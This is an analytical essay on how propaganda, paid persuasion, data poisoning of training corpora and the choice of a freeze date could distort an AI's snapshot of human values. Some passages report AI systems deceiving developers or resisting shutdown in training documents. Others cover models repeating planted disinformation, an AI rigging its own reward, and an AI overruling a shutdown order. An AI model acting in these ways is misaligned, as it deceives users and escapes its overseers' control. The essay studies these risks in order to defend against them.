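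Companies don't publish the training data of their commercial models, so the evidence about those models is less direct. Several could complete distinctive phrases from the state material when given the first half, which suggests the material was in their training data. Waight and colleagues also compared 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their language. Where the state had more control of the media, models gave more favourable answers about the government in the country's own language. The researchers note that this is only a correlation.

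Smaller languages may be more exposed. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which collects 118 million articles from state media, found that such articles make up as much as 17.8 per cent of web data in Uyghur, a language spoken mainly in western China. If a snapshot's makers used Uyghur web data to learn what Uyghurs value, some of what they learned would be the Chinese government's views.

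Waight and colleagues think the influence on AI models has so far been unintentional, because the governments wanted to persuade their own citizens and foreign readers. But they warn that states now have a reason to influence the models deliberately.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network may be an early deliberate attempt to shape training data. It is a large group of websites that republish claims from Russian state media and pro-Russian social media channels in dozens of languages. The sites attract few human readers, so some researchers suspect they are meant for search engines and AI models. They published 3.6 million articles in 2024, by one widely quoted estimate.

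In March 2025 NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time. NewsGuard asked about each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. Ordinary users probably write the second and third kinds of prompt less often than NewsGuard did.

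*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published later that year by Alyukov and colleagues in the Harvard Kennedy School *Misinformation Review*, reported a much smaller problem. In tests of four chatbots, about 5 per cent of the answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to sites in the network. The references tended to appear in answers to narrow questions that reliable sources had written little about. The researchers think these gaps, which they call data voids, explain the references better than deliberate manipulation does. The study was small, and its result, like NewsGuard's, depended heavily on the choice of questions.

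Neither test shows that the network has changed what the models learned in training. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so a model might quote a Pravda site that was not in its training data. A developer can fix that by changing the search results, but removing something from a trained model is harder.

The network's text can also reach models through more respectable sources. *SWARM* (2026), a dataset of Russian propaganda in search results, cites a report by the Digital Forensic Research Lab that Wikipedia articles, AI models and posts on X had referred to the network. Some developers have begun to filter their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose makers removed material they judged to be Russian state propaganda and filtered Russian text on some topics especially strictly.

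Data voids, or topics on which little has been written, would be a serious weakness in a snapshot based on text. Millions of people have written about abortion, so a few thousand extra articles would barely change the record. Far fewer have written about whether a computer program can suffer, and almost nobody has in smaller languages. A campaigner could supply most of the text on such a question. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) studies deliberate attacks of this kind on chatbots' searches.

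### Text that changes how a model behaves

Planted text might also change how an AI behaves, apart from what it concludes about human values. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training language models from scratch on the same ordinary web text. They gave one model extra documents in which AI systems behaved badly, for instance by deceiving their developers or resisting shutdown. Another model got extra documents in which AI systems faced similar choices and behaved well. The additions made up about 1 per cent of the training text. For a third model, they instead removed most discussion of AI.

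The researchers then put each model in thousands of imaginary situations and asked it to choose between a good and a bad action. The table shows how often the models chose the bad one before any further training. The researchers had written extra documents about the situations in the first column of figures, but not about those in the second.

| Training text | Situations like those in the extra documents | Other situations |
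|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about bad AI behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about good AI behaviour | 9% | 6% |

Developers normally train a model further to make it helpful and safe. After that stage, when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model given good examples still chose the bad action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model given bad examples also ended up better behaved than the ordinary one. Bad examples had a lasting effect when the researchers added them only near the end of the initial training, timing that an outside campaigner wouldn't normally control.

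The models were far smaller than leading commercial ones, and choosing between two written options is a crude test of behaviour. The experiment is still good evidence that text can shift a model's dispositions as well as its knowledge. For some of the tests, a group called Hyperstition supplied hundreds of thousands of stories about well-behaved AI, openly and with the researchers' agreement. A political movement could write stories about an AI that shares its values and post them on the web without any such agreement.

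A campaign to influence a model through its training data would need a great many articles. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, the main training text was 500 billion tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads), so 1 per cent of it was 5 billion. If each article has 700 tokens, the 3.6 million articles attributed to the Pravda network contain about 2.5 billion. That would be 0.5 per cent of the experiment's main training text, but less than 0.02 per cent of a 15-trillion-token collection, and developers usually remove duplicates. Tice and colleagues leave open whether a fixed amount of text would be enough to influence a much larger model.

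### Changing the record without changing anyone's mind

Every campaign in the earlier sections had to influence people. Bosniak organisers needed someone to tick a box, and a chatbot has to hold somebody's attention for several minutes. Text planted in training data changes the evidence about the public's values without changing the values themselves, even if no human ever reads it. It also differs from misreporting, because nobody has given a false answer about their own beliefs.

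Writing text to influence training data can be very cheap. If an AI model charges $5 for a million tokens of writing, 3.6 million articles of 700 tokens would cost about $12,600. At the prices in the previous section, 10 million paid conversations with a chatbot would cost $26 million and move a large country's opinion by less than one point. The two costs aren't directly comparable, because the articles would still need websites and a way past developers' filters, and nobody knows how far they would move an AI's estimate of human values. But a survey counts each person once, whereas web text is counted by the document, and one organisation can write millions of documents.

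Timing also matters less for web pages. A television advertisement has to run just before the freeze date because its effect on people fades within days, but a web page stays the same until someone changes or deletes it, so a campaigner could start years early and lose very little.

A government can also distort training data by preventing people from publishing their views. TildeOpen's developers cite Russia's law against "LGBT propaganda", which they say effectively makes it a crime to publish views on LGBT rights that differ from the state's. Russian text online therefore disproportionately reflects the official view, whatever Russians privately think. Filtering out that text removes some of the bias but doesn't recover the opinions people were afraid to publish.

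## Could an AI that infers values discount a campaign?

Planted text and paid persuasion can change a snapshot of human values, but an AI could treat the snapshot as evidence of what people value and discount the campaign's influence. A diner does the same with restaurant reviews after learning that the owner's friends wrote half of them. If an AI reasoned this way, a campaign before the announced date could change the record without changing the AI's goals or behavior.

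This is a good reply if a campaign has only created a false record of what people value, but a much weaker one if it has changed the values themselves.

### Opinions as evidence

Suppose an AI's goal depends on what people would conclude after long, well-informed thought. Nobody can do all that thinking, so the AI estimates the ideal conclusion from what people actually conclude. A campaigner sends people messages that distort their judgement, hoping to shift the AI's estimate.

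If the AI knows everything the campaigner knows, the campaigner can't predict which way the AI's estimate will move. For example, an AI might start by giving a 50 per cent chance that the public would approve of some policy on reflection, and then look at a survey. Without a campaign, a majority says yes 80 per cent of the time if people would approve on reflection, and 20 per cent if they wouldn't. A campaign for the policy raises these figures to 90 and 60 per cent.

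| Situation | Chance of a "yes" majority | AI's estimate after "yes" | AI's estimate after "no" | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign | 50% | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Campaign the AI knows about | 75% | 60% | 20% | 50% |
| Campaign the AI doesn't know about | 75% | 80% | 20% | 65% |

The campaign makes a "yes" more likely, but an AI that knows about the campaign gives a "yes" less weight, and the two effects always cancel exactly if the AI updates correctly. If the AI could foresee that a survey would raise its estimate on average, it should raise the estimate before seeing the survey.

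Private knowledge can give a movement a reason to campaign even if the AI knows about the campaign. Suppose a movement has private research showing that people would reject its policy on reflection. The AI's estimate would average 32 per cent without a campaign and 44 per cent with one it knows about, because the campaign makes the survey less informative and leaves the AI closer to its starting guess. A movement whose research shows that people would approve would do better not to campaign, since campaigning would lower the average from 68 to 56 per cent. The temptation to campaign is therefore greatest for movements that expect to lose on reflection, and an AI might reasonably treat a large campaign as a sign of such doubts.

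An AI also needs enough skill to recognise manipulation. One argument for optimism is that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as writing one. If a campaigner's AI drafts many messages and picks the one most likely to mislead, an equally capable AI working for the reader can make the same prediction and warn them. Defenders have to cope with every kind of attack, but people can also protect themselves by ignoring strangers, or by listening only to those who would be legally liable for deceiving them.

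An AI that interprets a snapshot years later would probably be more skilled than the campaigners were, but it might know less about the campaign. A company could delete its private polling and the results of its advertising tests, and perhaps nobody kept a record of what a chatbot told its users.

Even people who find this argument convincing accept that it simplifies the problem. Nobody has defined the ideal process of reflection, so it is unclear what the AI should estimate. Campaigners may know things about other people that the AI doesn't. Many designers also want an AI to defer to people, which involves more than using their opinions as evidence. If an AI is allowed to overrule an opinion because it suspects manipulation, it might overrule an order to shut down for the same reason.

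### When a campaign looks like moral argument

A campaign can avoid lies and threats that a careful AI could spot. For example, two people might have a long, friendly conversation about what the living owe to future generations, with an AI supplying one person's side to lead the other to a particular conclusion. If the argument contains a mistake, it is a philosophical one. The listener's own AI could identify it only if it knew which kinds of reasoning lead to the truth in ethics, and philosophers have not settled that.

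A campaign could generate several things that a sincere person might say and send the most persuasive, much as Hackenburg's team did in the British experiments. If the persuasiveness of sincere replies follows a bell curve, the best of 12 is on average about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. A sincere speaker would produce something that persuasive about once in 20 attempts, so one message that persuasive proves nothing, but 20 in a row would be very suspicious.

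However, the listener's AI sees only the replies the campaigner chose to send. A run of persuasive arguments for one conclusion might mean that someone selected them, or that the conclusion is right. This ambiguity matters only where the right answer depends on something other people know and the AI doesn't. A snapshot of human values is such a case, because the AI consults people to learn what it can't work out alone.

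The AI could instead learn what honest people tend to say and distrust anything unusual, but it would then also distrust honest people who change their minds in unusual directions. A filter trained on the opinions of a slave-owning society might have treated early abolitionists as victims of manipulation. Moral progress would then depend on which opinions the filter had been trained to accept, and anyone who tried to correct the filter would look like another attacker.

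### Subtracting the expected push

Economists have studied a similar problem in the workplace. *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmström, 1999) describes a model in which employers learn about a manager's ability from past performance and set wages according to the output they expect. Performance reflects ability, effort and luck, but employers can't see effort, so a manager works harder to look more able. The employers understand this, so they work out how much effort to expect and subtract it. *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrects some mathematical errors in the model but finds that the results stay qualitatively the same.

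Nobody in this model is fooled, but the manager still makes the effort because employers would subtract the expected effort from a lazy manager's results too, and conclude that the manager lacked ability.

Campaigners before a value freeze could face the same problem. If an AI expects a movement to gain four points by campaigning and subtracts four, a movement that doesn't campaign will appear four points less popular than it is. Every movement would have to campaign to avoid being underestimated. Discounting could therefore protect the AI's goals while the public still endured years of propaganda. An AI that could observe each campaign would avoid this problem, because it would subtract points only for campaigning that had actually happened. Television advertisements are easier to observe than fake accounts or private conversations.

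A short formula shows how much an AI can recover. Let *v* be what the public values, measured on a scale where the AI starts by expecting 0 with a variance of 1. The snapshot records

x = v + a

where *a* is the campaign's push. The AI expects a push of *m*, with a variance of *s*, and assumes that the push doesn't depend on *v*. If *v* and *a* both follow bell curves, the best estimate of *v* is

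(x − m) / (1 + s)

The AI subtracts the push it expects from the snapshot, then shrinks the result towards its starting guess, shrinking it more when it is less sure about the push. The shrinking factor is the covariance of the snapshot and the true value (1) divided by the variance of the snapshot (1 + s). The table shows the results for a snapshot of 3 and an expected push of 2.

| Variance of the push (s) | Estimate of v | Variance that remains |
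|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

An AI that knows how much a campaign shifted opinion can correct for the shift completely, however large it is. But uncertainty about the size of the shift destroys information that no amount of reasoning can restore, and with real campaigns that uncertainty is usually large. For instance, nobody knows how much of Georgescu's vote in Romania came from TikTok.

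### Why an AI might have to trust the record less

The size of the push also depends on how the AI uses the record. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) analyses this with examples such as a search engine that ranks websites. The engine is meant to estimate how good each site is, but it has only a score that owners can inflate. Some owners are better at this than others, and all of them inflate the score more when the engine gives it more weight.

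In one of the paper's worked examples, quality and skill at inflating scores vary equally and are unrelated. The table compares three weights the engine could put on the score. The errors follow from the paper's formula, assuming the average inflation is zero, and are scaled so that ignoring the score gives an error of 1.

| How the engine chooses the weight | Weight | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
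| It assumes nobody inflates the score | 1 | 1.00 |
| It keeps adjusting until the weight suits the data it gets | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| It commits in advance to a lower weight | 0.59 | 0.29 |

Taking the score at face value is no better than ignoring it. Repeated adjustment removes most of the error, but the engine does best by committing to give the score slightly less weight than seems justified. Lowering the weight slightly from 0.68 barely reduces accuracy, because that weight already suits the data. The lower weight also discourages inflation, which makes the score more informative.

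The commitment is hard to keep because, once owners have responded to the weight of 0.59, the data are cleaner and the engine would do better with a weight of about 0.74. Owners who expect it to switch to the higher weight will inflate their scores more from the start. An AI that tries to estimate human values as accurately as possible would have the same incentive to revise its discount after the freeze date. Its designers would have to fix the discount before any campaign began and prevent the AI from changing it later, even though a change would make its estimate more accurate.

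*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that as the stakes rise, people's actions reveal more about how good they are at gaming the system and less about how they would naturally behave. A snapshot of human values that decided a powerful AI's goals might largely record which movements were best at campaigning. The paper also finds that letting more observers see people's actions can make those actions less informative to the existing observers. A survey that helps a health ministry plan its services could become less useful to the ministry if an AI's goals also depended on the answers.

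A campaign can still be informative. Volunteers who spend their weekends knocking on doors reveal how much they care, and perhaps the AI should count the strength of people's preferences. Frankel and Kartik find that their advice can reverse if the decision-maker cares enough about the trait that drives the manipulation. But an AI would have to distinguish enthusiasm from money, since a company can pay canvassers who don't care about the issue.

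### Real change leaves nothing to subtract

In the search engine example, inflating a website's score doesn't change its quality. Misreporting and planted text likewise don't change people's values, but persuasion does. Subtracting two degrees corrects a thermometer that reads two degrees too high, but if someone has warmed the room by two degrees, the higher reading is already correct.

If a campaign really changes people's values, *v* + *a* is what they now value. An AI could still calculate *v*, their old values, but it would need a reason to prefer them. The earlier argument about surveys doesn't provide one, because it depends on the ideal conclusion staying fixed while the campaign distorts people's actual opinions. If the campaign also changes what people would conclude after long thought, the AI can estimate the new conclusion perfectly and still serve the campaigner.

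*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* illustrates the difficulty with Bob, whom an AI could turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. By his original preferences, Bob would never want to see this material, even if he later became a conspiracy theorist, but by his new preferences he would always want to see it, so no way of treating him is best by both standards. Most readers will side with the original Bob, but the paper points out that the influence can look desirable in a different story with the same mathematics, such as one where a teacher introduces a reluctant student to music that the student comes to love. An AI can't tell the two cases apart from the sequence of preferences alone.

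Always siding with the earlier preferences is also a problem, because those preferences may already be distorted. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, serving them will keep him one. A therapy chatbot that learned what a patient wanted at the first session might encourage unhealthy habits of thought that the patient would later have questioned. A value freeze would have the same effect on a society that had recently been through a successful campaign.

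Using people's values from before the campaign helps only if those values were more their own than the later ones. An AI that subtracted the effect of the Miami canvassers would be left with voters' earlier attitudes to transgender people, which came from parents, churches, television and politicians. The AI could instead ask whether people still endorse their new view once they know how they came to hold it, but Bob the conspiracy theorist might well pass that test.

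### Whether extrapolation would undo the change

Extrapolation could provide the missing standard if it led people to the same conclusions regardless of any campaign. Arbital lists three ways Yudkowsky's proposal would improve on a person's present judgement: more knowledge, more arguments and more self-knowledge. Each would undo the effects of some kinds of campaign.

More knowledge would remove beliefs that rest on falsehoods. This could matter a great deal for AI persuasion, because the most persuasive chatbots also made many false claims. Considering more arguments would help someone who had heard only one side because the other side could not afford to advertise. In Arbital's example, a person who wants revenge on a rival family gives up the idea after a long talk about how revenge affects civilisations.

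Self-knowledge could remove preferences that people hold only because they don't notice their own motives. Arbital gives the example of someone who campaigns against green shoes, supposedly out of goodwill, but changes their mind after seeing how much of their motive is bitterness towards the people who wear them. Likewise, a Texan might think less of a governor after learning that pleasant landscape pictures had caused the approval.

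A change of moral outlook may survive all three. Two people could know the same facts, hear the same arguments and understand themselves equally well, and still disagree about whether to harm one person to help five. If a chatbot shifts someone's view on this, as in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, more information might not reverse the change, because neither view is a factual mistake. Arbital itself says that people probably don't all start from the same underlying moral questions, so their extrapolated wishes may differ.

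Extrapolation could also make a campaign's effect larger. Yudkowsky's proposal asks in part what people would want if they "had grown up farther together", which seems to require forecasting how a culture would develop. Culture may be chaotic in the mathematical sense, meaning that small initial differences grow until they dominate the outcome, so a campaign that barely changed the snapshot could determine what the AI concluded. For example, if a campaign shifted the snapshot by 0.1 points on a 100-point scale and that difference doubled every ten years, it would cover the whole scale within a century.

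But chaos would not give campaigners much control. They could not forecast the distant result of a small push any better than the AI could, so the campaign would change the outcome without making it more likely to suit them. They could steer the outcome only if a culture were close to a turning point, such as a choice between two stable political or religious orders, and they knew which side each push would favor.

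The AI would struggle to make the forecast because the imagined society would contain AI systems as capable as itself and inventions that nobody has made yet. It could run the extrapolation from many slightly different starting points and look for what the results have in common, much as climate scientists can describe a region's typical weather without predicting the weather on a particular day. Averaging would reduce the effect of chance events, including some very small campaigns, but it would not remove an influence that was present in every starting point.

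Yudkowsky calls it "spread" when a person's extrapolated wish becomes unpredictable. He wanted the AI to keep options open in such cases, which would limit the damage if the AI could recognise them. But a campaign that had shifted nearly everyone's moral outlook in one direction would produce agreement rather than spread, and the AI would have no obvious reason to hold back.

### Rules that bind only the AI

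*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) proposes two mathematical conditions for making an AI's process for learning its goals safe from manipulation. A learning process is "unriggable" if the AI's actions can't change, on average, which goal it will learn. It is "uninfluenceable" if the goal depends only on background facts about the world, so that the AI's actions can help it discover the goal but can't alter it.

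They give the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and takes the answer as final. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask, so the process is riggable. If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals the answer, and the process is uninfluenceable.

An unriggable process can still go wrong. Suppose an AI is supposed to win a chess game, and a coin toss decides whether it plays white or black. Before the toss, the AI can swap its goal so that it gets its reward when the other colour wins. The chance that a white victory earns the reward is still 50 per cent, so the AI has not changed the average. But it now only has to lose, which is much easier. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but this example shows that an unriggable process can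 be influenceable.

Armstrong and colleagues use an envelope to show how to write a goal that an AI can't influence. If the AI is told to pursue whatever goal someone wrote and put in an envelope an hour ago, it can't change that goal. But if it is told to pursue whatever goal the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own and put it inside. This no longer works if the instruction refers to the goal the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the AI on.

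A value freeze is like the envelope from an hour ago and can meet the stricter condition. But the condition limits only what the AI can do. If someone bribed or persuaded the writer two hours ago, the AI would still faithfully learn the result. In the mathematics, campaigners are part of the environment that the AI learns about.

The blog post *Learning and manipulating learning*, which introduces the paper, gives an example of a proper learning process that can reach the wrong answer. An AI wants to know whether people prefer cake or death, and meets two guards, one of whom always lies. If it immediately asks one of them at random and accepts the answer, the learning process is proper even if it happens to ask the liar. A commenter on the post argues that the conditions also don't fully protect people from the AI. An AI with the fixed goal of making its teacher smile can't change that goal,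 but it has good reason to give the teacher a drug that causes smiling.

Designers could extend the last version of the envelope to cover campaigners by telling the AI to use the values people would have had if nobody had announced a freeze. A campaign that existed only because of the announcement could not affect those values. The AI would have to estimate them mainly from records made before the announcement. These would be fairly good on a question researchers had asked for years, such as Scottish independence, but poor on one few people had considered beforehand. The AI would also have to ignore anything people had learned from an honest public debate about the freeze. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs, so the designers would have to make these choices before the AI started work.

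## Who sets the date, and whether it is announced

An AI can't always undo the effects of a campaign that has changed what people value, so designers may do better to give campaigners less to gain. They could keep the freeze date secret, draw it at random, average people's values over a long period, or use a date that has already passed. They would also have to decide who picks the date, because whoever picks it can influence the snapshot without persuading anyone.

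### Picking a favourable moment

In many parliamentary democracies, the government can call an election before its term runs out. *The Electoral Benefits of Opportunistic Election Timing* (Schleiter and Tavits, 2016) measures what governments gain from this power, using 318 elections in 27 European countries between 1945 and 2013. It classes 44 of them as opportunistic, meaning that the government called the election early to exploit good polls, its own record or a weak opposition. Margaret Thatcher did this in Britain in 1983, after victory in the Falklands War.

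Prime ministers' parties won an average of 39 per cent of the vote in opportunistic elections and 31 per cent in elections held on schedule. Timing may not have caused all of this gap, because a government popular enough to risk an early election might also have done well a year later.

Schleiter and Tavits used constitutional rules to get around the problem. Some prime ministers can dissolve parliament whenever they like, while others need the consent of other bodies or can't do it at all. Many of these rules date from a war, a revolution or a country's independence, so they don't depend on how popular the present government is. Prime ministers with more freedom called more opportunistic elections, and their parties won more votes. Schleiter and Tavits estimate that good timing adds about 5 percentage points to a party's vote share, or a little over 2 points in Western Europe alone. The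 estimate assumes that the rules affect the vote only through timing, which nobody can fully test.

A government can gain these votes without changing anyone's mind, by choosing a day when more people already agree with it. Whoever picks a freeze date could do the same. A company could wait for a month when the public liked its products more than usual, and a government could wait for the patriotism that follows a successful war.

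Whoever sets the date can also start campaigning before anyone else knows there is one. In 2000 the Canadian prime minister Jean Chrétien called an early election partly because his main opponents had just reorganised their party and weren't ready.

The risks keep prime ministers from using this power more often. A government that loses an early election gives up the rest of its term, and some voters resent the manoeuvre. *Voter reactions to incumbent opportunism*, by Schleiter and Tavits, reports survey experiments in which opportunistic timing reduced support for the government. Someone who sets a freeze date would have less to fear, because they have no term of office to lose and the snapshot might already be complete by the time the public objected.

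A prime minister choosing an election date cares mostly about one number, the party's share of the vote, but a snapshot of human values would cover thousands of questions, and no date would suit the setter on all of them. The setter would probably choose a date to suit a few questions and accept whatever the public thought about the rest.

The UK took away its prime minister's freedom to choose the election date in 2011 and restored it in 2022. A fixed date removes the government's advantage, but it also lets every campaigner prepare. Announcing the date of a value freeze would likewise keep whoever sets it from benefiting from surprise, but would help everyone who can afford a campaign.

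### Dates that few people notice

An announcement doesn't help everyone equally. Most of the roughly 500,000 elected officials in the United States win office on a day other than the national Election Day. Anzia, in *Timing and Turnout* (2014), argues that these "off-cycle" elections favour organised groups such as teachers' unions, because few other people vote. In California, turnout in city elections is 35 percentage points lower when they are off-cycle than when they coincide with a presidential vote, according to Anzia's *How election timing affects voter turnout, outcomes* (2015).

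People with a lot at stake tend to vote whatever the date, so they make up a larger share of voters when turnout is low. Any other supporters they bring out also count for more. Anzia's *Election Timing and the Electoral Influence of Interest Groups* (2011) gives the example of a group that finds 500 extra votes, which are 5 per cent of the total if 10,000 people vote but only 1.25 per cent if 40,000 do. When two groups want opposite things, low turnout helps the larger and better organised one.

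Anzia tested this on American school districts, where teachers' unions are usually the strongest group and nearly always want higher pay. Districts with off-cycle elections paid experienced teachers over 3 per cent more than districts with on-cycle elections. The difference was only 1.5 per cent for newly qualified teachers, who tend to have less influence in their unions.

Other researchers doubt that the date changes results very much. Kogan and colleagues (2018), in *Election Timing, Electorate Composition, and Policy Outcomes*, studied more than 10,000 referendums on school taxes. They found that timing changed the share of voters who belonged to powerful interest groups, but probably not by enough to affect many outcomes. The largest effect was on age, with older people the most overrepresented group in special elections with low turnout. Evidence from school boards also suggests that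 even large changes in turnout make little difference to teachers' pay.

Turnout would matter a great deal if anybody could contribute to the snapshot, as in an open consultation, but not if the snapshot used a well-drawn random sample. If the organisers announced an open consultation only in a technical document, most of the public would not read it, but lobbyists, governments and AI companies would, and they are the most likely to exploit the advance notice.

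One remedy is to collect contributions on a day when people are already voting. *Election Dates and Voter Knowledge* (Hajnal and colleagues) reports that moving local elections to the date of a larger one greatly increased turnout in all of the dozen or more studies on the subject, often doubling it. Several American states now require this move. But the world has no common election day, and groups that benefit from an obscure date tend to defend it. Anzia found that teachers' unions and school board associations often testified against bills to move school elections.

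### What people do with advance notice

Parents have changed the date of a child's birth for a fairly small payment. In May 2004 the Australian government announced that it would pay $3,000 for every child born on or after 1 July, seven weeks away. Gans and Leigh (2009), in *Born on the first of July*, estimate that parents delayed more than 1,000 births to qualify, about a quarter of them by more than a week. Most did so by rescheduling a caesarean or an induced labour. Australia had more births on 1 July 2004 than on any day in the previous thirty years.

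In May 2010, the Spanish government announced that it would stop paying a €2,500 bonus for babies born after the end of the year. Borra, González and Sevilla-Sanz (2013), in *The Impact of Eliminating a Child Benefit on Birth Timing and Infant Health*, estimate that families brought forward more than 2,000 births, some by as much as three weeks. The number of slightly underweight babies rose, and so did deaths among newborns. An announcement that gives people even a modest incentive can do serious, unintended harm before the date arrives.

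Seven months' notice was too short for anyone to conceive a child in time. Austrians had almost ten months' notice before their government abolished a smaller bonus at the start of 1997, which left couples about three weeks to conceive a child who would qualify. Brunner and Kuhn (2013), in *Announcement effects of health policy reforms*, found about 8 per cent more births than expected in the last month of the bonus. They attribute the extra births to couples conceiving earlier than planned, and found no evidence that parents had moved the date of delivery.

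With more notice, people could change something more basic than a hospital appointment, and the same would probably be true of a value freeze. Seven weeks would be enough to run an advertising campaign or coach people on their answers, whereas several years would let a government rewrite its school curriculum or a movement recruit a generation of students.

The analogy is limited because each of these families could get the money by its own efforts, whatever other families did, while nobody could profit in the same way from changing their own values before a freeze. One person among eight billion has almost no effect on the average, and most people don't want to value different things. Shifting a whole population takes an organisation that expects to benefit and can pay for the work.

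Organisations need time to form, as the Bosniak coalition did in the months before the census. Short notice would therefore mainly keep out new movements. It would do little to stop a state broadcaster, a large church or a company with a popular chatbot, because they already have staff and an audience.

### A secret date

If advance notice causes the trouble, designers could give none. Cryptocurrency projects have often tried something similar with airdrops, in which a new project rewards its early users with free tokens that they can sell. The project counts only use of its service before a cutoff date. The Arbitrum network, for example, gave away tokens in March 2023 and counted only activity before 6 February.

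Messias, Yaish and Livshits (2023), in *Airdrops*, studied nine large giveaways and found that setting the eligibility cutoff before the announcement doesn't keep out people who are only there for the reward. These "farmers" use services that haven't announced a giveaway in case one comes later, as they did with the trading platform dYdX. Many run large numbers of accounts because projects often cap what each account can receive. One operator on the network ZKsync Era used more than 20,000 accounts to try to qualify for a giveaway.

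In each of the nine giveaways, recipients sent between 14 and 66 per cent of the tokens to an exchange in their first transfer, usually to sell them. Messias and colleagues see this as a sign of farming. Some genuine users must also have wanted the money, so the figures don't show how many farmers there were. On Arbitrum, transactions per account later fell to less than three-quarters of their level before the giveaway, which would make sense if the earlier rise in activity was partly for show.

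Farmers can speculate because they can make up a loss on one project with the next, and they can learn from earlier giveaways roughly what later ones will reward. The account that received the most tokens from a service called 1inch, nearly 12 per cent of the total, had taken part in at least 12 other giveaways. There might be only one value freeze, and campaigners would have no earlier freeze to learn from. A secret date would therefore probably deter more speculation the first time anyone used it than it does among cryptocurrency users.

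Even if the date of the freeze were kept secret, some people would have to know it. Messias and colleagues describe repeated suspicions that insiders have used advance knowledge of a giveaway to profit, and note that such people are hard to identify. In one case, observers suspected an employee of making $200,000 this way, but others later dismissed it as a coincidence. A leak before a value freeze could be worse than an announcement, because only one campaigner would know when to act.

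The public would also have to trust that the setter had chosen the date in advance and had not waited to see which day gave the best result. Cryptography can help. The setter could combine the date with a long random password, compute a short code from the two and publish only the code. Nobody could work out the date from the code, but once the setter revealed the date and the password, anyone could check that they matched the code. This would prove that the date had not changed, but it would not stop the setter from telling a friend the date or running its own campaign.

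### A date drawn at random

Designers could announce that they will record people's values every day for a year, then draw one of those days in a public lottery after the year has ended. The date couldn't leak beforehand because nobody would have chosen it. The setter would choose only the year, which is less valuable than choosing the day. If investigators later found that a campaign had contaminated the chosen day, designers could draw another from the same year, whereas Romania had to wait months for a new vote. Someone would still have to decide what counts as contamination, and might be tempted to keep drawing until a convenient day came up.

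Auctions show how people behave when they don't know which moment will count. In 1660 the diarist Samuel Pepys described an auction of two ships in which buyers could bid only until a candle burned out. On modern auction sites with a fixed closing time, many people wait until the last minutes to bid. *An experimental analysis of ending rules in Internet auctions* (Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth, 2005) compared a fixed deadline with a rule that keeps an auction open until ten minutes pass without a bid. In controlled experiments, this difference alone was enough to explain why late bidding was much more common on eBay than on Amazon.

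Füllbrunn and Sadrieh (2006), in *Sudden Termination Auctions*, tested a random ending with 216 participants in Germany. The researchers told each bidder privately what the item was worth to them, between 100 and 200 points. Three people then bid against one another over several rounds, and the highest bidder paid the second-highest bid. The researchers compared three ways of ending the auction:

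- It always ended after six rounds.
- It had a 50 per cent chance of ending after the fifth round, and otherwise ended after the sixth.
- It could end after any round, with a 5 per cent chance after the first, 10 per cent after the second and so on, up to certainty after the twentieth.

With a fixed end, experienced bidders offered a small part of the item's value until the last round, and then almost all of it. With the 50 per cent rule, they made this jump in the fifth round. When the auction could end at any time, the typical experienced bidder offered the full value from the first round. The final prices were about the same under all three rules, and so was the chance that the item went to the person who valued it most.

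A random freeze date is more promising because the effect of persuasion fades, while a bid stays in place. Bidders in the experiment could not lower their bids, so an early bid still counted in full at the end, at no extra cost. A campaigner who advertises early has to keep paying to maintain the effect.

Take the earlier example of a 4-point burst of advertising with a 14-day half-life, which leaves about 3.8 points if it runs the day before an announced freeze date. If the date will instead be drawn from a whole year and the burst comes early in that year, the average gain is the sum of the remaining effect over all the days, divided by 365:

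(4 × 14 / ln 2) / 365 ≈ 0.2 points

The burst has the same total effect as a steady 4-point gain lasting about 20 days, and the lottery is unlikely to pick a date within any particular 20-day period. To gain an average of 3.8 points, the campaigner would need about 18 such bursts spread through the year, assuming their effects add up.

That price would put off many campaigners. A small charity that could have paid for one well-timed burst would drop out, while a rich government might pay for all 18. The public would also face a year of propaganda instead of a few intense weeks. A random date makes the snapshot harder to move, but it could increase the richest campaigners' influence relative to everyone else's.

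### Averaging over a period

The AI could use the average over the whole year instead of drawing one day from it. In the example, the same burst would still add 0.2 points, but with certainty.

| Rule | Average gain from one burst | Chance of gaining at least 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Announced date, burst on the day before | 3.8 points | 100% |
| Date drawn from a year, burst early in the year | 0.2 points | 8% |
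| Average of the year, burst early in the year | 0.2 points | 0% |

The best rule for preventing a campaign from changing the result depends on how evenly opinion is split. Suppose the AI follows the majority, and 49 per cent of people support a policy before the campaign. With a random date, the burst has about an 8 per cent chance of producing a majority, because it raises support by more than one point for only 28 days. With an average, the burst has no chance of producing one. But if support starts at 49.9 per cent, the burst always produces a majority with an average, and only about 20 per cent of the time with a random date.

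An average over a year also gives little weight to the days just after a terrorist attack or a national team's victory, whereas a day drawn at random could be one of them.

Averaging over ten years would reduce the effect of the same burst further, to about 0.02 points. But the AI would learn what people valued over a decade rather than what they value now. If most people changed their minds halfway through because of good new evidence, half of the record would reflect the view they had given up.

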